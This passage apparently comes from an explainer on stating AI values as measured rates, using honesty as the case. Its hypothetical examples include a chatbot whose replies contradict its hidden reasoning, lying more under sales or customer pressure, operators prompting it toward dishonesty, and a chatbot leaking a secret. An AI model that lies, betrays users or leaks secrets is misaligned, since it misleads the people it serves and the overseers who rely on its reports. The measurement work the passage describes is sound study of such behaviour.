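| Rate | 12 replies (0.012%) assert something that the model's hidden reasoning treats as false |
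| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.006% to 0.021%, before allowing for the judge's errors |

These figures cover ordinary use, where few people give the chatbot a reason to lie. A second line could report results from 200 contexts written to tempt it, such as a sales target or an angry customer, with 500 samples of each. It might lie in 1.8% of those replies overall and in 41% of the replies to its worst context. The interval for the 1.8% should reflect the variation among the 200 contexts, because the 500 replies to each prompt are not independent tests of honesty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* suggests also measuring how far system prompts can push a model toward either end of a scale. For honesty, that would show how easily an operator's instructions could make the chatbot less honest.

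Someone who has these figures may still want to say simply that the model is honest. That claim is reasonable if the model drafts routine letters and doubtful if it sells insurance, so specifying the use in effect sets the threshold for calling the model honest.

The claim "This model never betrays a user" has no exact equivalent when values are stated as rates measured from samples, and the closest is an upper bound. For example, if a model betrays no users in three million independent samples from stated contexts, its rate of betrayal in those contexts is below one in a million at 95% confidence. For the chatbot that wrote the email, the claim would be that it leaked the secret once in 10,000 samples of one prompt, and the claim would have to include the prompt's wording.
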